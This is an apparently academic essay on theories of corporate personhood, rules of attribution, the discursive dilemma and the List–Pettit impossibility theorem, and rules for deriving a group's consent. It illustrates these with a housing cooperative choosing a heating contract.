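Dewey traces the fiction theory to Pope Innocent IV, who reigned from 1243 to 1254. Innocent used it to explain why nobody could excommunicate a cathedral chapter or find it guilty of a wrong. A chapter has neither a body nor a will, so the penalty had to fall on each of its priests individually. In the nineteenth century, the German jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny defended the theory by comparing a corporation to a child, who can own property but needs a guardian to manage it.

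If Savigny is right, only the chair ever consents, and the law counts her consent as the cooperative's, much as Hobbes allowed an overseer to act for a bridge. Her authority cannot come from the cooperative, because there is nothing there to give it. Both her authority and its limits must come from the rules that set up the fiction that the cooperative is a person.

The concession theory grew up with the national state, whose rulers saw guilds, communes and religious congregations as rivals. On this theory, only the people empowered by the grant can consent for a corporation, and only within the grant's limits. English judges once applied those limits strictly. In 1875 the House of Lords ruled that a company registered to make railway carriages had no power to finance a railway in Belgium, so its contract to do so was void. Although an individual can adopt a deal that his agent had no power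 to make, the shareholders could not make this contract valid even by unanimous approval, because the company itself lacked the power.

The most famous American statement of the theory comes from *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), in which Chief Justice John Marshall called a corporation "an artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law" and "the mere creature of law". Lamoreaux and Novak, in their *Introduction* to a volume on American corporations, treat this as the basic rule until well into the twentieth century. But the Court ruled against New Hampshire, which had rewritten the college's royal charter to bring the college under state control. It held that the charter was a contract, which the Constitution forbade the state to impair. So a state that creates a corporation may still have no right to change the terms afterwards. The case did not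 settle what happens when a state reserves that right in the charter, as many states later did, or whether the college's trustees and scholars formed a group that could outlast any charter.

Marshall's two phrases also combine two claims that Dewey thought had nothing essential in common. The fiction theory concerns what a corporation is, and the concession theory concerns where its powers come from. A state can create something real, such as a regiment. The American lawyer Arthur Machen made the same point when he said that an artificial lake is not an imaginary lake. A legal system could also treat every club with written rules as a person, without requiring permission, and still regard that personhood as a fiction.

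The concession and fiction theories can have opposite effects. A generous charter can give a corporation wide powers under the concession theory, while the fiction theory may excuse it from liability on the ground that something without a soul cannot do wrong. Dewey thought American corporations had often "had it both ways", since the courts treated them as entities when giving them clear title to property but sometimes let them escape obligations by treating them as mere names.

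A corporation created by a state is not necessarily part of that state, as a recent American case shows. Buses run by New Jersey Transit injured one man in Manhattan and another in Pennsylvania, and both sued outside New Jersey. A state is generally immune from suit in another state's courts unless it consents, and the agency claimed New Jersey's immunity. Howe, in *Supreme Court rules that New Jersey Transit can be sued*, reports that the justices unanimously rejected the claim in March 2026. New Jersey had set the agency up as a corporation that could make contracts, hold property and answer for its own debts. The governor could appoint and remove its board members and veto their decisions, but this did not make the agency part of the state. The law firm FBT Gibbons explains in *Supreme Court rules state-created corporations are not always entitled to sovereign immunity* that such control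 is weak evidence, because a state ultimately controls every body it creates.

### Groups that come before their charters

The German legal historian Otto von Gierke rejected Savigny's theory while German lawyers were drafting a civil code. Maitland, who translated some of his work, summarized his view of a corporate body as "a living organism and a real person". On this theory, the cooperative itself consents through its officers, who are its organs in roughly the way a hand is an organ of a person. The group's own constitution sets the limits on those officers. A state can regulate the group from outside, as it regulates people, but registration only records that the group already exists.

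Gierke's view has some appeal for anyone who has watched a club keep its habits after all its founders have left. English writers who shared it liked to quote the jurist A. V. Dicey, who said that when twenty men bind themselves to act together they create a body that differs from them "by the very nature of things". Dewey agreed that the body differs from its members but could not see why that made it a person. A family differs from its members too, and in most legal systems a family cannot own a house or sign a contract. Maitland noticed this himself, remarking that the groups with the most moral personality often have the least legal personality.

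Contract theorists avoid the question of how a group can consent by referring only to its members. In their view, the consent of a cooperative with 300 members is the consent of those 300 people, who have agreed to let a chair act for them within the limits they agreed on.

An example from Dewey is awkward for the theory that a corporation is just a bargain among its members. Under the old common law, a married woman generally could not make a contract. If several married women had formed a corporation, Dewey doubted that anyone would have denied its power to contract, although none of its members had that power. The theory also has trouble with outsiders. If a member of the cooperative owes money to her dentist, the dentist cannot seize a three-hundredth of the boiler. The members' agreement can't explain this by itself, because the dentist never signed it. *Ernst Freund as Precursor of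 the Rational Study of Corporate Law* credits Freund, an American lawyer writing in 1897, with seeing that the corporate form protects property both from outsiders and from members who want to leave with their share. A contract theorist can say that the law adds this protection to the members' bargain, but then the corporation is more than a bargain.

### Hobbes's companies and thieves

In much of chapter 22 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes sounds like a concession theorist, since a town or a chartered trading company exists by the sovereign's authority and its representative must keep to the sovereign's letters. But he also discusses private bodies, which subjects form among themselves without letters. A family under its father is a lawful private body. A gang of thieves is unlawful because it has no public authority at all, yet Hobbes still says that the thieves unite themselves in one representative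 person. A strict concession theorist would deny that any such person exists. Hobbes thinks a group becomes one body by having a common representative, and that the sovereign's permission makes the body lawful. He is not a real-entity theorist either, since he denies that the thieves have any unity before they have a representative. He comes closest to the contract theory on how a group forms and to the concession theory on what a chartered body's officers may do. One can also ask whether such a person is a fiction, and Skinner and Runciman disagreed on a similar question about Hobbes's state.

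The chapter also gives members a remedy that subjects lack against their sovereign. A member who thinks the body has injured him can take the case to the sovereign's judges, because the body is only his fellow subject. This is hard to reconcile with the argument that nobody can complain of what he has authorized. Hobbes could answer that the body can injure a member only by acts that go beyond the letters, which the member never authorized. In that case, an outvoted member of the cooperative could sue over a contract that the charter forbids, but not over a foolish one that it permits.

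### A cancelled charter

Suppose the state cancels the cooperative's charter because the board has filed no accounts for three years. The 300 members keep meeting in the laundry room. In May they elect a new chair, and she tells the heating supplier, "We consent."

Under the concession theory, the corporation no longer exists, so she cannot speak for it, though she may have bound herself or the people who asked her to sign. Under the real-entity theory, the group still exists and has lost only a licence, so it has consented even if no court will enforce the contract. Under the contract theory, the answer depends on whether the members meant their agreement to outlive the charter. If they did, she is the agent of 300 people, who may each be liable for the supplier's bills.

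The fiction theory gives no answer, because legislators can keep up a fiction for as long as they find it useful. Under English law, when the registrar strikes a company off the register and dissolves it, its property passes to the Crown. If a court later restores the company, the law deems it to have existed throughout. In *Metaphor and Metaphysics in Company Law* (Walker 2015), a lecture by a retired British judge, Lord Walker recalls a remark that "deemed" can cover "what is obvious, what is uncertain and what is, in the ordinary sense, impossible". A contract signed while the company was dissolved may therefore turn out to be the company's contract. None of the four theories predicts this rule, but it sensibly protects people who went on trading without knowing about the dissolution.

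### Dewey and Hart on asking what a corporation is

Dewey thought that such cases needed no theory of personality. He distinguished defining a thing by its inner nature from defining it by its effects. Trees behave the same whether or not anyone gives them rights, but people and corporations act differently depending on their rights and duties. That is reason enough to give corporations rights and duties, and a court need not find an essence they share with human beings.

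He also argued from history that each theory had served opposite ends. Some people treated trade unions as real persons to sue them, and others to raise their standing. Some denied unions' personhood to hamper collective bargaining, and others to protect union funds from damages claims. The French jurist Léon Duguit denied that the state was a person and the English political theorist Ernest Barker insisted that it was, but both wanted it to answer in court for what its officials did.

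This shows that a theory of personality doesn't determine a practical conclusion by itself, but the theory may still add something to an argument. It is worth knowing that drunk driving is dangerous, even though that fact can support both heavier penalties and more night buses, depending on what else one believes. The concession theory also seems to have at least one direct consequence, that a group without a grant is not a corporation. Dewey could reply that this merely restates a legal rule that some countries have and others could do without.

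The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed what a corporation is in his inaugural lecture at Oxford in 1953. According to the obituary *H. L. A. Hart 1907–1992*, the lecture mainly criticized legal philosophers' preoccupation with definitions. Hart compared "corporation" with a word like "trick" in a card game. To understand what a trick is, we need to learn when a player counts as having taken one, not look for an extra object on the table. Likewise, to understand "corporation", we should ask under what conditions the law accepts a whole sentence such as "Smith & Co. owes White £10".

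Hart's view differs from the fiction theory, which holds that "Smith & Co." names nothing and that lawyers are therefore pretending. For Hart, a sentence about the company can be plainly true, just as it can be true that a player has taken a trick in a card game. "The cooperative consents" would then be true when the person designated by the rules has done what they require, so the useful task is to find out what those rules are.

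### Rules of attribution

Judges call these rules *rules of attribution* and use them to decide whose act, knowledge or intention counts as a company's. The leading case is *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995). According to vLex's report, two of Meridian's investment managers in Hong Kong, Koo and Ng, misused their authority to put money Meridian managed into a scheme to take over a cash-rich New Zealand company and pay for it with the target's own assets. New Zealand law required a company to give notice once it knew it had a substantial stake of this kind. Meridian gave none, and its board and managing director knew nothing about the shares.

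To decide whether Meridian had known, Lord Hoffmann, giving the Privy Council's judgment, described three sets of rules. A company's primary rules, found mostly in its constitution and in company law, provide for instance that a board resolution counts as the company's decision. The general rules of agency let employees and others act for the company. If neither set would make sense of a particular law, the court must work out a special rule by asking whose act or knowledge that law was meant to treat as the company's. The notice rule was meant to tell the market quickly who was buying, so the knowledge of Koo, who bought the shares with Meridian's authority, counted as Meridian's.

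Lord Hoffmann wrote in *Meridian* that "there is in fact no such thing as the company as such", only the applicable rules. This is closer to Hart's view than to Innocent IV's, although it sounds like Innocent's. Hoffmann added that a different law might need a different rule for attributing acts to a company. For example, a company is not necessarily guilty of manslaughter if an employee with authority to drive a lorry kills someone by driving recklessly.

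Earlier judges had tried to find the one person who was the company's mind. Lord Denning compared a company to a human body, with a brain at the centre and employees as its hands. Walker objects that only a very small company with simple business has one person who is its mind for every purpose. He describes a supermarket that was prosecuted for selling an 18-rated video to a fourteen-year-old boy. The supermarket had a defence if it had no reasonable grounds to think the boy was under age, and the court looked at what the cashier knew rather than the directors.

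Whether conduct is attributed to a company depends on the claim being made, so the same conduct can count both as the company's own act and as a wrong against it. In *Saxon Woods Investments Limited and others v Costa* (2026), a UK Supreme Court case, a company and its investors had agreed to work towards a sale by the end of 2019. The board put its chairman, Francesco Costa, in sole charge of the sale process. He thought a later sale would fetch more, so he delayed it and misled his fellow directors. The pandemic then destroyed the prospect of a profitable sale. Erskine Chambers, a barristers' chambers, reports that the courts below held the company itself in breach of the agreement. The Supreme Court held that Costa had also breached his duty to the company, even if he sincerely believed he was acting in its interests, because a director may not secretly pursue a strategy that conflicts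 with the board's.

Hobbes's argument about the sovereign would treat these two questions as one. Costa's delay counted as the company's act when the investors complained, yet the company could still have a complaint against him. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court had similarly let a company's liquidators sue former directors for using it in a fraud involving carbon credits. The defendants could not defeat the claim by attributing the directors' dishonesty to the company the directors had damaged. One judge said that whether attribution was appropriate was an open question in each claim.

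In another recent case, *Veranova v Johnson Matthey*, a buyer claimed that the seller had given a warranty dishonestly. Lewis Silkin's *No piecing together knowledge to establish fraud in warranty claim against company* (2026) explains that the court refused to combine several executives' innocent states of mind to find the company dishonest. At least one person whose mind counted as the company's had to be dishonest. The court distinguished another 2026 case, *Synthos v Ineos*, because the contract there expressly attributed the knowledge of several named people to the seller.

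The reasoning about fraud is also useful for consent that depends on understanding. Suppose the cooperative's chair signs a heating contract without noticing a clause about the building's security cameras, and the treasurer has read the clause but doesn't know the chair is signing. Nobody has knowingly agreed to the cameras. The signature may still be enough to form a contract, but it would be odd to say that the cooperative gave informed consent because one officer consented and another had the information.

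### Where the rules run out

The theories are more useful when no settled rule applies. A conspiracy needs at least two parties, and English judges have had to ask whether a director can conspire with a company of which he is the sole director. On the fiction theory, there seems to be only one party. A real-entity theorist should also doubt that there are two, since one man is not a group, but a concession theorist can say that the state has created a second party. Mondaq's *High Court finds agreement between a company and its sole director* reports that the High Court accepted that such an agreement may be the basis of a conspiracy. One argument in favour was that a company can already contract with its sole director, and a contract also requires an agreement. Dewey would have had the judge ask why the law treats combinations more severely than individuals, and whether a man with a company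 poses the same danger. That is probably the better question, though the answer may still depend on whether one thinks the company is a second party.

Rules of attribution are even less help when it is unclear which group is the corporation. In 1900 most of the Free Church of Scotland joined another church, but a small minority refused. Four years later the House of Lords awarded the Free Church's property to the minority because it found that the majority had departed from the church's founding principles. Real-entity theorists were indignant because they thought a living body should be able to change its mind and remain the same body. Dewey replied that a bad decision under one theory does not prove the rival theory, since there may be other ways to reach a better decision. Parliament found another way in 1905, when it passed an act to divide the property between the two sides.

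A rule that the chair's signature counts as the cooperative's could not have settled a dispute like that. If the cooperative split over its conversion and each side elected a chair, the heating supplier might get a yes from one and a no from the other. The supplier would have to know which side was still the cooperative before it could apply the rule.

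## Groups whose views differ from their members' views

Even when everyone agrees which group is the cooperative and who sits on its board, the board's votes can leave it unclear what the board has decided. Suppose the charter tells the board to accept a heating contract if the supply is reliable and the price is within budget, and to reject it otherwise. The three board members, Ines, Paul and Ruth, all apply this rule correctly but disagree about the facts:

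| | Is the supply reliable? | Is the price within budget? | Accept the contract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paul | Yes | No | No |
| Ruth | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No, 2–1 |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each member's are consistent. Most of the board think the supply is reliable, and most think the price is within budget. The charter requires them to accept the contract in exactly those circumstances, but most want to reject it. Each condition has the support of two members, but only Ines thinks both are met. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

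The dilemma is not a freak result. Each member can hold any of four combinations of views about the two conditions, so a board of three can divide in 64 ways, six of which produce the dilemma. If all 64 were equally likely, it would arise about 9 per cent of the time. On the same assumption, the figure approaches 25 per cent as groups grow, because both conditions win a majority about a quarter of the time, but only about a quarter of the members accept both, far short of a majority. Real opinions rarely divide so evenly, so these figures are not forecasts.

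### The problem in courts

The American legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed the problem in appeal courts. In *Unpacking the Court* (1986), they imagined a convicted man who appeals on two grounds, a coerced confession and a badly chosen jury. One judge accepts only the first ground, another only the second, and the third neither. If the judges vote on each ground separately, both grounds fail by two to one and the conviction stands, although two of the three judges think the trial was defective. Kornhauser and Sager thought this unfair to the defendant but granted that deciding issue by issue might help courts treat similar cases alike.

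Kornhauser and Sager later called the problem the "doctrinal paradox". In *The One and the Many* (1993), they argued that neither way of voting is always better, and that judges who face the paradox should hold a "metavote" on which to use. The judges would first discuss, for example, whether the outcome or the reasons for it matter more. A metavote might not help the cooperative's board much. If Paul and Ruth mainly want to stop the contract, they will choose to vote on the contract itself, and the metavote will in effect be a vote on the contract. A board would do better to choose its method before anyone knows how the members will vote.

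Like courts, promotions committees, trusts and political parties have to decide connected questions, which may arise months apart. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, imagine a party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending, and a majority could easily vote no. Each vote looks reasonable on its own, but together they would give the party an inconsistent programme.

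### The List–Pettit theorem

Christian List and Philip Pettit showed that replacing majority rule with another method would not solve the problem if that method shares a few of majority rule's features. *P* means "the supply is reliable", *Q* means "the price is within budget", and ¬ means "not". *P* ∧ *Q* means that both are true, so under the charter's rule, accepting it amounts to accepting the contract.

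The group has *n* members, with *n* at least 2. *X* is the set of propositions they must judge, which includes *P*, *Q*, *P* ∧ *Q* and the negation of each. Φᵢ is the set of propositions that member *i* accepts, and Φ is the set that the group accepts. A method of combining judgments is a function *F* that takes the members' sets and produces the group's. List and Pettit consider six conditions:

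| Condition | In plain words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The method works whatever the members think, provided each member's own judgments meet the last three conditions below | *F* accepts every possible (Φ₁, …, Φₙ) of this kind |
| Anonymity | It makes no difference which member holds which views | *F*(Φ₁, …, Φₙ) = *F*(Φσ(1), …, Φσ(n)) for every reordering σ of the members |
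| Systematicity | The group's judgment on a proposition depends only on which members accept it, and in the same way for every proposition | There is one function *f* such that φ ∈ Φ exactly when *f*(δ₁(φ), …, δₙ(φ)) = 1, where δᵢ(φ) is 1 if member *i* accepts φ and 0 otherwise |
| Completeness | The group accepts each proposition or its negation | For every φ in *X*, φ ∈ Φ or ¬φ ∈ Φ |
| Consistency | The group never accepts both | For no φ in *X* are φ and ¬φ both in Φ |
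| Deductive closure | The group accepts whatever follows from what it accepts | If Φ entails φ, and φ is in *X*, then φ ∈ Φ |

The theorem states that no *F* satisfies all six.

Most of the proof follows from the board's votes. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that whether the board accepts a proposition can depend only on how many members accept it. Exactly two members accept *P* (Ines and Paul), two accept *Q* (Ines and Ruth), and two accept ¬(*P* ∧ *Q*) (Paul and Ruth). The board must therefore accept all three propositions or none.

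- If it accepts all three, it must also accept *P* ∧ *Q*, which follows from *P* and *Q*. It then accepts both *P* ∧ *Q* and ¬(*P* ∧ *Q*), which is inconsistent.
- If it accepts none of them, completeness requires it to accept *P* ∧ *Q*, since it has not accepted the negation. But *P* follows from *P* ∧ *Q*, so it must accept *P* after all, which is a contradiction.

For a larger odd number of members, we can add people in pairs, one who affirms both conditions and one who denies both. Each pair gives all three propositions one more supporter, so the argument still works. If the number is even, half the members may accept *P* ∧ *Q* and the other half accept its negation. The group must then accept both or neither, which violates consistency or completeness.

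The theorem also applies to two-thirds and unanimity rules, because they treat members and propositions evenly. The most questionable condition is systematicity, which List and Pettit themselves call demanding. The charter already treats the contract differently from the two conditions, because the decision on the contract is supposed to depend on them.

### What the ways out cost

A board that wants a complete and consistent view has four options. It can affirm both conditions and accept the contract, or it can reject the contract and affirm only the first condition, affirm only the second, or deny both. Each of the first three options overrides the majority on one question, and the last overrides it on two.

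If the board votes only on the premises, which are the two conditions, and applies the rule to the results, it accepts a contract that two of its three members would reject. This procedure gives up systematicity, but it allows the board to give the supplier reasons that match its decision.

With more conditions, a group can even decide against the view of every member. List and Pettit give an example from Pettit's earlier work in which three workers who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different condition, so each condition passes by two to one, and the company gives up the pay rise although every worker opposes doing so.

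Voting on premises also gives members a reason to vote insincerely. If Paul pretends to doubt the supply, the board votes two to one that the supply is unreliable and rejects the contract, as he wanted. The members must also agree on which questions are the premises. The charter specifies them here, but in many arguments people disagree about which claims are premises and which are conclusions.

A yes-or-no vote also doesn't record how sure people are. Suppose Ines is 60 per cent sure of each condition and regards them as independent. She affirms both, but thinks there is only a 36 per cent chance that both hold (0.6 × 0.6), so she has reason to vote against the contract as well. Kornhauser and Sager (2004) describe a similar case in *The Many as One*. Three policymakers would all reject a drastic cut in car emissions once they combined their probabilities, but a vote on the premises would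 approve it. Kornhauser and Sager also describe a case that favours voting on the premises, and they object to adopting either method for all cases.

**Voting on the conclusion.** If the board votes only on whether to accept the contract, it rejects the contract, and most members get the result they want. But this method gives up completeness, because the board then has no view about the supply or the price. It cannot tell the supplier which to improve, though improving either might win a second vote. If the minutes also record the majorities on the conditions, the board is on record as agreeing that the contract meets every condition in the charter and still rejecting it.

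The two methods also risk different mistakes. Anyone who accepts the contract accepts both conditions, so whenever the contract wins a direct vote, both conditions would win too. Voting on the premises therefore produces a "yes" whenever a direct vote does, and in some other cases. According to Kornhauser and Sager, the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz showed that a direct vote never does worse at avoiding a mistaken "yes", while voting on the premises never does worse at avoiding a mistaken "no". A mistaken "no" may be the greater danger if the old boiler is about to fail, but the board has more reason to fear a mistaken "yes" if it can't undo what it agrees to.

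The board could defer to one member. It then accepts the contract if Ines decides and rejects it if Paul or Ruth does. Its views are as consistent as that member's, but it has given up anonymity. List and Pettit call the member a dictator or plenipotentiary, and the second word comes from the medieval formula of full power. They add that the members could limit the role to cases where the votes clash and allow an appeal. The board's views still don't all match the majority's. If Paul decides, the board officially thinks the price is over budget, but the other two members disagree.

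Other solutions work only in some cases. Discussion might bring the members closer together. If Paul persuaded Ruth that the supply is reliable, the board would accept the contract whether it voted on the premises or on the conclusion. More generally, majority voting gives consistent results when an odd number of people can stand in a line so that, on each question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. The person in the middle then agrees with every majority, so the majority views are consistent if hers are. Ines, Paul and Ruth cannot form such a line because each of them is alone on one of the three questions and would have to stand at one of the line's two ends.

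A high enough threshold also prevents contradictions. With *k* propositions, more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the members must accept a proposition for it to pass. Fewer than one in *k* members then reject any proposition that passes, so at least one member accepts all of them. Because that member's views are consistent, the group's are too. The board has three questions and three members, so the threshold is more than two thirds, which means all three must agree, and the Board would settle none of its questions this way.

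The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* discusses distance-based procedures, which select the consistent view closest to the members' views. If we measure distance by counting disagreements, the views of Ines, Paul and Ruth each differ from the board members' answers in a total of four places, so the three tie for closest.

### Groups as agents

List and Pettit gave their account of such groups in *Group Agency* (2011). Raimo Tuomela, reviewing the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, lists their three conditions for being an agent. An agent has states that depict how things are, states that specify how things should be, and a capacity to act when the two don't match. A board that notes the flats are cold, aims to keep them warm and buys heat seems to meet all three.

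Such a group needs consistent judgments, since it can't act on a decision both to sign and not to sign. The theorem shows that no method can treat members and questions evenly, answer every question, and stay consistent whatever the members think. The group must therefore sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject. Pettit concluded in *Groups with Minds of their Own* that some organizations are minded in a way that is "starkly discontinuous" with their members' minds.

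List and Pettit deny that a group has a spirit beyond its members. They hold that the members' views on all the questions together determine the group's views, but that the members' views on one question may not determine the group's answer to it. For example, a second board might have one member who affirms both conditions and two who deny both. Its members would divide on the contract just as Ines, Paul and Ruth do, with one for and two against. But if both boards vote on each condition, the first board accepts the contract and the second rejects it.

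List and Pettit contrast this with a theory they find in Hobbes and call the authorization theory, in which a group is a single agent because its representative is. If the cooperative let Ines decide everything, its views would be hers. We could truthfully say that the cooperative thought the price was fair, but we could say the same thing by talking about Ines and the people who authorized her, so List and Pettit consider the group agent redundant. In the worker-owned company, by contrast, no worker holds the combination of views that the company ends up with. Pettit has since allowed for both kinds of group agent, one with an authorized spokesperson and the other with a constructed voice.

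The dilemma is also awkward for Hobbes, who let an assembly be a representative because he thought its majority gave it one voice. But majority votes on connected questions can contradict each other even when each member's views are consistent.

### Commitments, operative members and proxies

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert explains group views by the members' joint commitments rather than by combining their individual judgments. On her account, a group believes something when its members are jointly committed to believing it as a body. They form this commitment by openly showing one another that they are ready to make it, and none of them can cancel it alone. Suppose Ines sums up a meeting with "So we can trust the supply and afford the price", and the others nod. Paul may still privately think the price is too high. But if he tells the supplier that the board thinks so, Ines and Ruth are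 entitled to rebuke him.

On Gilbert's account, the three tallies don't show what the board believes until its members commit themselves to a result or to a way of reaching one. This seems right for three people around a table but less convincing for 300 residents, most of whom have shown no readiness to believe anything about heating. Gilbert can say, though, that the residents jointly committed themselves to letting the board decide.

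Tuomela's account handles large groups more directly. He distinguishes a group's operative members, who have the standing to form its views, from everyone else. Roughly, a group believes something when its operative members jointly accept it as the group's view and the others go along with it, or at least ought to. The board members would be the cooperative's operative members, and the other 297 members need not have heard of the contract.

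In his review, Tuomela objects that List and Pettit start from people's views as private persons. A member can also ask, "What should we do as a group?" Paul might reason that, although he finds the price too high, the board has found it acceptable, so as a board member he should vote to sign. If Ruth reasons the same way about the supply, the contract passes three to nothing. Good committees probably often work like this. But Paul might also think that the members elected him to voice this kind of doubt, and the board's rule doesn't require him to abandon it.

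Ludwig's account of proxy agency involves only the beliefs and intentions of individuals, not those of a group mind. The chair's signature counts as the cooperative's because the members have given her a role in which what she does counts as something they do through her. If the charter defines the board's decision as whatever follows from its votes on the conditions, the board can accept a contract even if most of its members think it shouldn't. The account suits consent particularly well because consent is an act, not a belief. A householder can consent to a visit she thinks is a bad idea, and on Ludwig's view a cooperative can consent without having any beliefs of its own.

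### Whether group views are a manner of speaking

A sceptic can go further and say that talk of group views is only a manner of speaking. When people say the market is nervous, they mean many traders are nervous. "The board thinks we should sign" may likewise be shorthand for a claim about its members, Ines, Paul and Ruth.

The discursive dilemma defeats the simplest version of this objection. If the board votes on the premises, "the board thinks we should sign" is true, but "most board members think we should sign" is false, so the first can't be short for the second. The sceptic needs a longer translation that mentions all the members' judgments and the rule for combining them. List and Pettit can reply that this translation loses something useful. Of the 64 ways in which a board of three can divide, 16 lead it to accept the contract when it votes on the premises. A supplier who wants to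 know whether the board will budget for the supplier's bills needs to know that the board accepted the contract, but not how its members divided.

The members, or at least some individuals, choose the group's procedure, which Tuomela mentions as another reason to doubt the group's independence. But they can choose a procedure without holding every view it produces, just as two people can agree to toss a coin without both choosing heads.

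*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* looks for evidence of group agency in how the US Supreme Court influences later cases. When the court faces a discursive dilemma, its opinion may state premises that only a minority of the justices support. The paper proposes that if later cases give those premises as much weight as rationales with majority support, the court has a mind of its own. If they give those premises less weight, talk of the court's mind is only talk of its members' minds. This is a reasonable test of how judges treat the court, but judges might treat it as a single mind only because that is a useful legal convention.

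The sceptic may therefore be right that groups don't have minds, but still needs to distinguish what the board has decided from what most of its members think.

### Why a poll can get the decision wrong

Suppose the charter requires the board to vote on the two conditions and makes the contract binding if both pass. Both pass, so the cooperative has accepted the contract. But if the supplier telephones all three board members and asks whether they accept it, two will say no. The supplier would then wrongly conclude that the cooperative had refused, even though the members answered accurately. If the charter instead has the board vote on the contract itself, a supplier who asks only about the two conditions would wrongly conclude that the cooperative had accepted. Neither mistake is a sampling error, because the supplier asked every member.

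The supplier can find out what the board has decided by checking which questions must be put to a vote under the charter and how the board voted on them. If the charter states only that the board decides on contracts by majority, the natural reading is that the members vote on the contract itself, so the cooperative has refused. The votes on supply and price would then be part of the discussion. If the charter is unclear, the supplier should ask the board to settle the question and not rely on whichever tally suits it.

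Voting on premises makes sense for judgments, which can be right or wrong, but much less for preferences. Kornhauser and Sager describe three friends choosing between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia wants the bistro because she thinks its food is better. Jane wants it because it is nearby, although she thinks the ribs are better. Lisa wants the ribs because she thinks they are better. If they voted first on whether quality should decide, and then on which food is better, they would choose the ribs, although two of them want the bistro. Friends wouldn't normally choose a restaurant that way, because each has the final say over what she wants and doesn't need a good reason for it.

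Consent to give up one's own claim is similar in this respect. A householder may refuse to share her energy readings for a bad reason or for none. Suppose 200 of the 300 households think the outside party would keep the readings secure, 200 think it would put them to good use, and only the 100 that think both agree to share them. The board could conclude from the majority vote on each question that sharing is a good idea, but only 100 households would have consented.

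## Rules for deriving a group's consent from its members' consents

Consent does not require reasons, so a rule for deriving a group's consent should combine what the members accept, not their reasons for accepting it. The most familiar rules are unanimity and majority rule.

### Unanimity and majority

If the cooperative can agree to something only when all 300 members do, no member loses a claim she hasn't given up herself. But any one member can then block the other 299, even by missing the vote because she is in hospital. Majority rule counts every vote equally and lets the cooperative act whenever 151 members want it to, but the same 151 people can win every time.

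A unanimity requirement protects dissenters when the group must act to give permission, but not when it must act to refuse. Suppose a group's heating contract renews automatically each May unless the members object. If the objection must be unanimous, one member who likes the supplier can commit all the others for another year.

In sections 95 to 99 of *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke argues that naturally free people can form a community only with the consent of everyone who joins, but that the majority may decide for them afterwards. He says a community must move one way to remain one body, and it has to go "whither the greater force carries it", which he equates with the consent of the majority. He adds that unanimous consent is "next to impossible" in practice, because illness and business keep many people away from any large meeting and those who come disagree. He compares joining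 a society that required unanimity to Cato's entering the theatre only to walk out again.

Locke's practical argument is reasonable, but his comparison with a moving body is not. Rousseau, in *The Social Contract*, called force "a physical power" and could not see what moral effect it might have. He was attacking the supposed right of the strongest, not Locke, but the objection applies here too. A traveller may have to give his purse to a brigand with a pistol, yet he has no duty to give it up if he can keep it. Likewise, the fact that 200 members might be able to overpower 100 doesn't explain why the 100 ought to accept the result of a vote. The majority may not even be stronger, since 151 pensioners would probably be weaker than 149 builders.

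Nyirkos reads Locke's "greater force" as a natural law that moves physical and political bodies alike, so that what happens agrees with what ought to happen. This may explain why Locke saw no gap in his argument, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts that the two agree. Hamel and Roussin (2014) argue that, for Locke, the majority's power is legitimate only under moral conditions set by natural law. *Rights and Revolution* argues against Locke that majority rule has moral force only when certain background conditions hold. Waldron (2009), in *The physics of consent*, finds it remarkable how little sustained discussion majority rule has received, and counts Locke's contribution as one page.

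Locke has a better argument that does not mention force. People who unite to act as one body each agree to be bound by its decisions, since otherwise their agreement would leave them as free as before. But the blog post *John Locke's Argument for Majority Rule* points out that this shows only that they need some binding procedure, not that it must be majority rule. Locke allows a community to agree expressly on a number larger than the majority. Rousseau, in the chapter *That We Must Always Go Back to a First Convention*, asks what right a hundred men who want a master have to vote on behalf of ten who don't. He answers, much as Hobbes had in *De Cive*, that majority voting is itself a convention, which everyone must have accepted at least once.

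### Consenting to a list

Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, compare such rules using social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine people's preferences. Each member *i* reports the value *u*ᵢ(*c*) she gives each option *c* and which options she accepts, which are those whose value reaches her own threshold *τ*ᵢ. She may therefore accept the option she likes least, or reject the one she likes best.

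The rule then returns every option the group consents to, which could be all of them or none, and someone later chooses from that list. In the cooperative, the members' answers might produce a list of acceptable heating systems, from which the board would pick one. This fits consent better than an election does, because an election has to produce a winner, whereas a group may want to refuse every option. The group also decides on each option separately, so it avoids the contradictions that can arise when members vote on logically connected questions.

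Dong and colleagues give three grounds for refusing an option: too few members accept it, it burdens a minority disproportionately, or a clearly better option is available.

A threshold addresses the lack of support by requiring a minimum share of members, *α*, to accept an option. The group consents to *c* when *s*꜀ ≥ *αn*, where *n* is the number of members and *s*꜀ is the number who accept *c*. If *α* is 60%, an option needs 180 of the 300 members. Unanimity is the case where *α* is 100%. At 50%, 150 acceptances are enough, although this would be a tie under Hobbes's method of cancelling votes. The right level depends on the matter, and Dong and colleagues mention 40% and 90% as possibilities.

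Threshold rules are provably the only rules that meet four conditions. First, the verdict on an option depends only on who accepts that option. Second, it doesn't matter which members they are. Third, two options get the same verdict if each member values them equally. Fourth, an option the group accepts stays accepted if one more member accepts it. These conditions are attractive, but a rule that meets them can't distinguish scattered objections from those of a united minority.

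### How 61 members can block what 239 accept

Suppose the cooperative is considering a gas boiler, an oil boiler, a pellet boiler, a heat pump and a connection to the city's heating network. The gas boiler's flue would run past the bedrooms of 61 members, who all reject that option and rank it last. The other 239 members accept it, far more than the 180 that a 60% threshold requires.

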